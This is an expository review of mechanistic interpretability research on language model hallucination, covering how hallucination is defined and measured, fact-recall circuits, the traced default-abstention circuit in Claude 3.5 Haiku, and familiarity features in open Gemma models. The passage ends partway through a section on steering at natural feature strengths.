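# Mechanistic accounts of language model hallucination and whether they reduced it

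## What counts as a hallucination and how it is measured

Large language models sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent, confident tone they use for facts, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a model asked where an obscure athlete was born may name a city without grounds, when "I don't know" would have been a better answer. Early work on text generation used the word more narrowly, for output that was unfaithful to a source, such as a summary with claims that weren't in the article. The meaning broadened once people began asking models questions without supplying a source text.

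A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain those predictions from the computations inside the network. Some researchers in this field have looked for the cause of hallucination in those computations, hoping that an explanation would also help them find a way to reduce it. It is hard to judge whether it did, partly because studies differ in which failures they call hallucinations and in the totals they use to calculate error rates.

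A workable definition of a hallucination is a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or that the model has no basis for. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. Statements without a basis include lucky guesses, which checking answers against a key won't detect. Abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information, is not a hallucination. It also differs from refusing a harmful request, which a model may do even when it could answer.

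Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *HalluLens*. They count an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its prompt, and treat truth about the world as a separate matter. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date but consistent with the training data, so they class it as a factual error, not a hallucination. The broader definition would count it as a hallucination because it is false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to combine the competing definitions into one. They also want every evaluation to state its reference "world", such as a knowledge base or a document, which is sensible under any of the definitions.

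### Three cases under one name

The simplest case is a wrong answer to a question that has a known answer. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact stored and fail to produce it. To tell these apart, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ask each question in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and sampling settings without adding hints. If any variant produces the right answer, the fact was accessible. If none does, the fact is probably missing or out of reach, although more variants might still have found it. About ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels. The correction methods they re-evaluated on two models worked far better on errors that some rephrasing could already fix.

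A model can also make a false commitment, which means answering a question when neither its training nor its prompt supplies an answer. Bang and colleagues test for this by asking about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, so any detail the model gives is fabricated. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that nobody can settle, reading passages that do not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Better recall would not help with any of these, so the only correct response is to abstain. The distinction between false commitments and ordinary wrong answers is not always clear, because a real but obscure athlete is much like an invented one to a model that has learned nothing about her.

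Another kind of hallucination is a statement that contradicts a supplied document. Bang and colleagues give the model a text in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and ask where they took place according to that text. Answering "Paris" counts as a hallucination, even though the Games were held there. The error comes from using stored knowledge instead of the document, so a method that strengthens recall could make it more likely.

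Studies often merge these cases. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses the label "factual hallucination" for both answers that contradict known facts and fabricated answers to unanswerable questions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes them more carefully, using a document-based benchmark and separate tests of stored knowledge and invented entities. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, and four had done so in their own work. The confusion affects results, since detection methods in their re-evaluation were more likely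 to flag answers that openly expressed doubt than confident errors, which give readers no cue to check them.

Merging different kinds of hallucination is a particular problem for mechanistic work, because an explanation of one kind may not apply to another. Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation that their account covers unanswerable questions but not wrong answers to answerable ones.

### Counting wrong answers

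Suppose a model gets *c* questions right and *w* wrong, and abstains on *a*. Three error rates are in common use:

- wrong answers per question: *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*)
- wrong answers per attempt: *w* / (*c* + *w*)
- wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly: *w* / (*w* + *a*)

Two of these measures are called "hallucination rate". Bang and colleagues use the term for the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use it in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 hard factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, for the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, including those answered partly correctly. The firm keeps that formula in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test.

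The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 39% and 81%. But if we ignore partly correct answers, those figures imply that Haiku was wrong in about 58% of its attempts and GPT-5 in about 56%. Haiku had the lower hallucination rate because it attempted far fewer questions, though the answers it gave were no more reliable.

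A made-up example shows how this affects claims of improvement. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 100. Engineers then add a detector, a program that scores each answer for likely error and withholds the suspicious ones. It withholds 180 wrong answers and 60 right ones. For comparison, suppose the engineers had instead withheld 240 answers at random.

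| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong as share of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 600 | 300 | 100 | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| With detector | 540 | 120 | 340 | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Random withholding | 440 | 220 | 340 | 22% | 33% | 39% |

The lottery uses no information about which answers are wrong, yet it lowers the last rate from 75% to 39%. About 36 of the 49 points by which the detector appears to cut hallucination on that measure would therefore have come from answering less. The lottery also accounts for 8 of the 18 points on wrong answers per question, and it leaves only the rate per attempt unchanged.

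A model can lower that rate by attempting only easy questions, so the rate should be reported with coverage, the share of questions that the model attempts. In the example, coverage falls from 90% to 66%. At the extreme, Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Most benchmarks, by contrast, reward guessing. Caution also leads to false abstentions, which are abstentions on questions that the model could have answered. The detector adds 60 of them and the lottery adds 160.

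Models vary widely on this trade-off. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B abstained 57% of the time and got 27% of its attempts wrong, while GPT-4o abstained 4% of the time and got 45% of its attempts wrong. GPT-4o correctly answered 53% of all questions, compared with Llama's 32%, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers, calculated from these rates.

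Jackson and colleagues combine right answers (*c*) and wrong answers (*w*) in an index, 100 × (*c* − *w*) divided by the number of questions. In the example, the original model scores 30, the detector 42 and the lottery 22, which is the desired order. But the index treats a wrong answer as being as harmful as a right one is valuable, so withholding answers at random raises the score of a model that is wrong more often than right. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

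Any attempt to answer an unanswerable question is wrong, so the hallucination rate per attempt is always 100% and can't distinguish between models. The useful figure is the share of unanswerable questions that the model tries to answer, considered alongside how often it wrongly declines answerable ones. Studies that test models on supplied documents often count claims or individual words instead of questions, so their percentages aren't comparable with question-based rates.

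### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that researchers usually take apart. The layers add to the vector; they do not replace it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector of token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

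*x*ᵢ(*ℓ*) = *x*ᵢ(*ℓ* − 1) + *a*ᵢ(*ℓ*) + *m*ᵢ(*ℓ*)

where *a* is the output of the attention heads in that layer and *m* that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running sum at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the vector at the current position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common interpretation is that the layer acts as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix tests for stored patterns and the second outputs the information associated with those that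 match. Because the outputs of heads and layers are added together, an experimenter can delete or swap one and measure how the prediction changes.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates recall with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". In an idealised version, the network combines the two names at "Jordan", and an MLP layer there adds associated facts, such as that he plays basketball. The network must then move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word.

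Geva and colleagues established the usual account of how language models recall facts by studying GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the early layers, information about the subject builds up at the last token of its name. Cancelling the early MLP updates there cut the presence of subject-related words in that token's vector by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. The relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final position, and attention heads in the later layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68% of prompts, at least one attention update by itself favoured the word the model produced.

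Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order in four newer models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters by transplanting vectors between prompts. For example, the vector at the country's position in "The capital of France is" was replaced with one from a prompt about Japan. In early layers, this changed the answer to the donor prompt's answer in 90–100% of cases, while the same transplant at the final position did so in about 2%. In late layers the pattern reversed. The relation began to control the final position 10 to 16 layers before the specific entity did. Information can therefore be present in the network for many layers before it affects the next word.

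Later work has complicated this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT and Llama models fit it, but that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more to recall than the MLP layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that suffices to retrieve a given fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The set typically included several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts at least one other set also sufficed. Disabling one set may therefore leave the model able to retrieve the fact through another. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes the final answer as a sum over many attribute-extracting heads, some driven mostly by the subject and others mostly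 by the relation, and found that some heads contribute irrelevant attributes.

Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their account does not by itself explain errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extended it to wrong answers by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. Some errors barely depended on the subject, as when a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Others depended on it heavily. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but it draws on a real association that also produces the right answer about where he studied. In errors of this sort, the recall mechanism works normally but produces a false answer. Of 8,787 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, 1,406 (16%) depended on the subject more than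 the average correct answer did, which is a strict threshold because many correct answers must also fall below it.

Attempts to read or change such processes often use features, probes and steering. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations (the vectors inside the network) that responds to one recognisable property of the text. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a claim is false, from the activations. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering means adding a vector to the activations, or removing one, while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. The activation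 *x* becomes *x* + *αd*, where *d* is the direction and *α* is the strength. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but showing that the model's output depends on it requires an intervention such as steering.

### Three kinds of fix

Methods for reducing hallucination differ in how much they require anyone to understand about the network.

Circuit-based fixes depend on an account of which components do what. Nguyen and colleagues first locate a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that drive whether the model answers or abstains, and then train a classifier on the contributions of those components alone. To check that they picked the right components, they train the same classifier on an equal number of components from outside the set, which should remove the method's advantage.

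Signal-based fixes need a readable signal inside the model but no theory of how it got there. HaMI, a detector in the same comparison, learns from whole activation vectors which answers are likely to be hallucinated. Most probes are signal-based too, as is a steering vector made by subtracting the average activations on wrong answers from those on right ones.

Ordinary fixes need neither. They include training a model on examples of abstention, rewarding it for confidence that matches its accuracy, and adding retrieved documents to the prompt. Some detectors also need neither, such as semantic entropy, which samples several answers to one question and measures how much they differ in meaning.

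A method can be hard to classify when it uses a signal that a circuit study found but that others could have found without it. A fair test is whether the method would still work if the circuit account were false. A probe trained on labelled answers would still work, even if the account inspired it. Abstention training may well act on the components that a circuit study describes, but its designers did not need the description. Before crediting a circuit account with reducing hallucination, one would want a fix based on it to outperform both a plain probe and an ordinary method at the same coverage.

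## A traced circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that declines by default

The best-known circuit account of hallucination comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produces several kinds of output. In one case study, they examined why the model sometimes declines to answer when it lacks a fact and sometimes makes up an answer. In their account, the model declines to answer questions by default, and features for familiar people or answerable questions switch that default off. Haiku may hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the requested fact.

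### How to make an attribution graph

The evidence comes from attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make them. Single neurons in an MLP layer often respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can follow the effect of one feature on another through the layer's computation.

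At each token, the transcoder computes two things for layer *ℓ*:

*f*(*ℓ*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*ℓ*) *x*(*ℓ*))

*m̂*(*ℓ*) = *D*(1→*ℓ*) *f*(1) + … + *D*(*ℓ*→*ℓ*) *f*(*ℓ*)

Here *x* is the residual stream, *f* is the list of feature activations, *m̂* is the estimate of the MLP output, and *E* and *D* are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the estimates for that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both inaccurate estimates and feature activity, so only a few features are active at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its estimates are far from perfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

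To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct these errors with "error nodes", which supply the difference between each estimate and the real MLP output. They also copy the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each token) from the real model and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

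With the attention patterns fixed, the influences on a feature add up, and the feature becomes active if their total exceeds its threshold. One feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Error nodes have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace an influence back any further than one of these nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the less important parts, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and name each group after what the texts that activate it seem to have in common.

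Because the graph describes the replacement model, it can only suggest hypotheses about Haiku. To test them, Lindsey and colleagues raise or lower the activity of a group of features in Haiku itself and see what changes. They chose the feature labels and groups before measuring these effects. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because their interventions guarantee some of the predicted effects on other features.

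### The default and what switches it off

Haiku's response to an unfamiliar name depends on the format of the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". Training on ordinary text encourages such guesses, since the next word in a sentence like this is usually a sport. But when a user asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word", Haiku apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. The researchers attribute the difference to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The apology is an abstention, since the question is harmless, although the researchers call it a refusal.

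The researchers made a graph for the first word of the apology and another for the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. From these they propose the following circuit:

1. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when the assistant disputes the premise of a question or says that it lacks information.
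2. "Unknown name" features strengthen them further. A general feature for first names helps to activate the "unknown name" features, which suggests that the network treats names as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.
3. Features related to sport push towards naming a sport. For Batkin, the "can't answer" features have the stronger effect, and the model begins to apologise.
4. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

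To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 3. The conversation format contributes 6 and an unknown name contributes 2, so the total for Batkin is 8 and the feature is active. For Jordan, the name contributes nothing and the "known answer" features subtract 8, so the total is −2 and the feature is off. If a half-familiar name activated the "known answer" features half as strongly, they would subtract 4, and the feature would still be off with a total of 2. Weak recognition could therefore be enough to stop the model from abstaining.

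The researchers needed a hypothesis before they could find this circuit. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, but here the model answers partly because certain features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the team found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking for features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This approach is reasonable, but it would miss any cause of answering or abstaining that does not differ between familiar and unfamiliar names.

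The interventions mostly had the predicted effects:

| Question | Change to the features | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Raise "unknown name" | Does not abstain |
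| A paper by Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly lower "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually abstains |

The Batkin result is good evidence that these features can turn an abstention into a hallucination. The results for Jordan are weaker. Lowering the "known answer" features only sometimes produced a sign of uncertainty, such as the word "Underspecified", which is quite different from the apology about Batkin even though both questions asked for one word. Raising the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain. Perhaps the suppression from the "known answer" features was too strong to overcome, or the circuit has parts that the graph does not show.

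Lindsey and colleagues add that they had to change the features by large amounts relative to their activity on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Large changes can show that a feature can affect the output, but its effect at ordinary activity levels may be much smaller.

### The paper that Karpathy did not write

The researchers induced the claim that Batkin plays chess, but they also examined a hallucination that occurred naturally. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he did not co-write it.

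For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the case study. Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one of his papers. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with active "can't answer" features and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer, and stronger activation had a stronger effect.

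On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, although more weakly than for Jordan. In the graph, these features suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially reduced the activity of the "known" features, the suppressed features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

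The experiment therefore supports the claims that, for this prompt, features associated with familiar names and known answers were active during a hallucination, and that suppressing them strongly enough prevented it. Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that recognising Karpathy's name activated the features, and that the network in effect predicted from his fame that it could name a paper. They say they have "some evidence" for this interpretation, which is plausible but depends on several things they did not test.

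One open question is whether the features' natural activity caused the error. Setting the features to zero would be a good test, because it removes their contribution and does nothing else. In the paper's introductory example of an inhibition experiment, however, the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their original value. This could make the model abstain even if the features' weak natural activity had contributed little to the hallucination.

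It is also unclear whether Haiku lacked the answer. Karpathy has written papers, and the model may have stored some of their titles but failed to produce one. Kim and colleagues' method of asking a question in many wordings could have helped settle this. If another wording had produced a real title, the "known answer" features would have been correctly active, and the error would have been in recall.

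A third gap is the lack of a comparable question that the model answers correctly. The Jordan question is a poor comparison for the Karpathy one because they differ in subject and difficulty. A better test would be to ask for papers by several equally famous researchers and compare the prompts that produce real titles with those that produce false ones. If the "known answer" features were equally active in both groups, they would indicate that a name is familiar but not whether the model is about to make a mistake.

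If Lindsey and colleagues are right about Karpathy, the label "known answer" is questionable, because the features were active when the model did not know the answer. They acknowledge that the mechanism may reflect only a plausible guess, based on the people or things in the question, about what the model is likely to know. Such a circuit would work well when the model's familiarity with a subject predicts whether it knows the answer, and would be least reliable for obscure facts about famous people.

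### How much the case study can support

The evidence from four names and a few prompts is enough to show that such a mechanism can operate. Lindsey and colleagues claim little more than that, describing their examples as "existence proofs" and saying they can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

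The case study did not measure how often Haiku hallucinates, or what share of its hallucinations involve this circuit. Some kinds of hallucination probably don't involve it. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. Obama is famous and most models can recall his birthplace, so a circuit like Haiku's would correctly switch off the default. The error would come later, when the model retrieves the wrong city. The circuit also does not explain why a model might contradict a document in its prompt.

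Lindsey and colleagues did not test a way to reduce hallucination either. The features they lowered on the Karpathy prompt also help Haiku answer questions correctly. Lowering them made the model less certain about Michael Jordan's sport, so lowering them on every question would probably cause many false abstentions. A useful fix would have to distinguish the features' weak activity on the Karpathy prompt from their stronger activity on the Jordan prompt, and work on a large set of questions at a stated coverage.

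The method is also open to doubt. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the replacement model predicts the effects of changing a feature. One layer after the change, its predictions were reasonably similar to the real effects (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the errors grew considerably in later layers. They also report typically trying an intervention at several layers and using the layer with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to test whether a group of features can influence the output, but it tends to make the influence look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

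*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a small artificial network whose computation is known, that a cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the network's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. If the same happened in Haiku, the direct connection between the conversation format and the "can't answer" features might stand for a longer process. The interventions could not rule this out, because they would still change the output as predicted. Such an error would matter more for any attempt to repair a particular connection than for the broad claim that familiarity suppresses abstention.

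### Later work on the method

Another limitation is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Geva and colleagues showed that during recall, attention heads carry facts about a subject from its name to the end of the prompt. Something similar must happen in Haiku's circuit, since information about whether "Michael Jordan" is familiar has to reach the position where the model begins its answer. The original graphs can't explain how the heads select that information.

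Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to fill this gap. The score that determines how much a head attends from one token to another is a product of the vectors at the two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, so researchers can see which pairs contributed most. The method explained several cases in Haiku that the original graphs had left open, including how the model picks an option in a multiple-choice question, but the "can't answer" circuit was not among them.

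Kamath and colleagues' closest result concerns how Haiku judges an answer that someone else has supplied. When asked to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model relied on two sets of attention heads, one that responded when the colour and the object matched and one that responded when they did not. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check simple sums. Haiku may therefore be able to detect a false statement by a different route from the one it uses to produce an answer, which could matter for hallucinations. But the researchers did not examine whether these heads affect the "can't answer" features or respond to a false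 paper title that the model has written itself.

Other researchers can now make attribution graphs. In May 2025, Anthropic released its software for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). That August, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations jointly reviewed the work that followed. Several groups had re-implemented the method, mostly on models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters, and had reproduced many of the original paper's findings. The review also describes limits that apply to Haiku's circuit. A graph shows how a model handled one prompt, not its general procedure, and error nodes often hide the important steps.

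Having to group features by hand is one obstacle to studying more prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this task to a language model. They tested it on questions such as the capital of the state that contains a given city, which require first identifying the state. Their system found a group of features for this intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically. A similar effort could show how often "known answer" features are active when a model hallucinates, but they did not test this.

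No one appears to have published a full replication of the default circuit in a newer Claude model or an open one. Part of it has independent support, since Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown entities in open models. The default is harder to test because it requires a model that has learned to abstain. A model trained only to continue text may distinguish Jordan from Batkin and still name a sport for both, as Haiku did outside the conversation format. Other models may reach the decision differently. In the ten open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, signals to answer build up first and signals to abstain come later.

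## Features for known and unknown entities in open models

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in models that anyone can download. They used about 35,000 names, compared with four in the Claude case study. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, they found one feature that is active mostly on names the model can give correct facts about and another that is active mostly on names it can't. Strongly activating the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every question. Later experiments confirmed that the two features track familiarity, but cast doubt on how much the model relies on them.

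### How to find a familiarity feature

The researchers took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts. For each one, they had the model complete statements about attributes listed in the database, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and they discarded entities with exactly one right answer. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are approximate, because a model can correctly guess some attributes of entities absent from its training data.

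They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, where earlier work on recall had found that information about a subject builds up. To split these vectors into features, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. An autoencoder of this type computes

*a* = JumpReLU(*xE* + *b*)

*x̂* = *aD* + *c*

where *x* is the residual stream, *a* is the list of feature activations and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. The matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c* are learned. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a penalty proportional to the number of active features. Each row of *D* is one feature's direction.

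Each feature gets a separation score for every type of entity:

*s* = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

For features that detect unknown entities, the sign is reversed. The researchers wanted features that work for all four entity types, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types and picked the top one. For example, a feature that scores 0.5 on every type would beat one that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens.

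The scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four types were mostly in the middle layers. The unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men".

As a further check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
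|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half the songs. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity feature was active on about a fifth of them. Some new titles may resemble older ones, and if so, these cases could be the sort of false recognition that Anthropic's researchers suspected in Haiku. This check did not test whether the model made up facts about the songs.

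Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the predictability of the token in a large sample of web text (at most 0.07 in any of the three models). They tested this because the end of a famous name is easy to guess from its beginning, so the features might simply have been responding to predictable text.

### Steering the model towards abstention

The causal tests used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions when it lacks information. The researchers turned the statements into questions and asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted abstentions by searching the answers for typical phrases, such as those about lacking access to real-time information.

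The researchers steered the model by adding a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The unknown-entity direction raised abstention to almost 100%, while the known-entity direction lowered it slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the known-entity direction was added. Anthropic's researchers got a very similar result when they raised the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin.

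They also tried removing the unknown-entity direction. For every weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, they computed

*W* − *W d*ᵀ*d*

where *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1. The edited matrices can no longer write anything along *d*. Abstention fell sharply, which is arguably better evidence than the steering because it does not push the model to extreme values. But the comparison with random features covered only steering, so it is harder to tell how specific the effect of the removal was.

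The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not lower abstention. The original autoencoders were trained on Gemma's base model, which had no chat training, yet their directions changed the chat model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training used a distinction the base model had already learned.

Near-total abstention is not a way to reduce hallucination. The same steering made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player, because the added vector is the same whether or not the model knows the answer. The vector's norm (length) was also about twice that of the residual stream. Results varied erratically with steering strength. Asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. With steering, it abstained at strengths of 200 to 400, but at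 500, within the range used for the main tests, it called him a professional soccer player.

### Effects on attention and expressed certainty

A familiarity feature could affect an answer by changing how the model retrieves facts. Ferrando and colleagues identified attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that copy attributes from a name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promoted the names of his teams, "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

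Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The researchers used a strength of 100 here, about a fifth of what they used to induce abstention. They compared the average change across later heads with the effect of each of ten random features. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The known-entity direction increased attention significantly more than at least seven of the ten did in every model.

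This suggests that a false sense of familiarity might cause a hallucination by making the heads draw more strongly on the name's vector, even though the vector does not contain the requested fact. The experiments show that the features can change attention, but they do not trace any hallucination to this cause.

The researchers also asked Gemma 2 2B yes-or-no questions beginning "Are you sure you know" and naming an entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the known-entity direction slightly strengthened this leaning. Steering with the unknown-entity direction made the model less inclined to say "yes" about known entities.

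Recognising a name is different from knowing the answer to a particular question about it, so the researchers ran a separate experiment to find features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They used the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, excluded abstentions, and read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They scored each feature by the difference in its average activation between right and wrong answers and, as before, chose the feature with the highest score on its worst entity type.

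One feature is most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Distinguishing answers this way is closer to detecting hallucinations than recognising names is, but the model's familiarity with the entities may account for part of the result, since wrong answers are more common for unknown entities. The test also left out basketball players because the model abstained on almost every question about them.

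### What the features do at their natural strength

Steering with such a large vector can push a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two Gemma 2 2B features at values that occur naturally. They first confirmed the main findings. On 800 entities that were not used to select the features, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. The increase was smaller than in the original study, perhaps because they used the lower end of the strength range and had a language model classify the answers.

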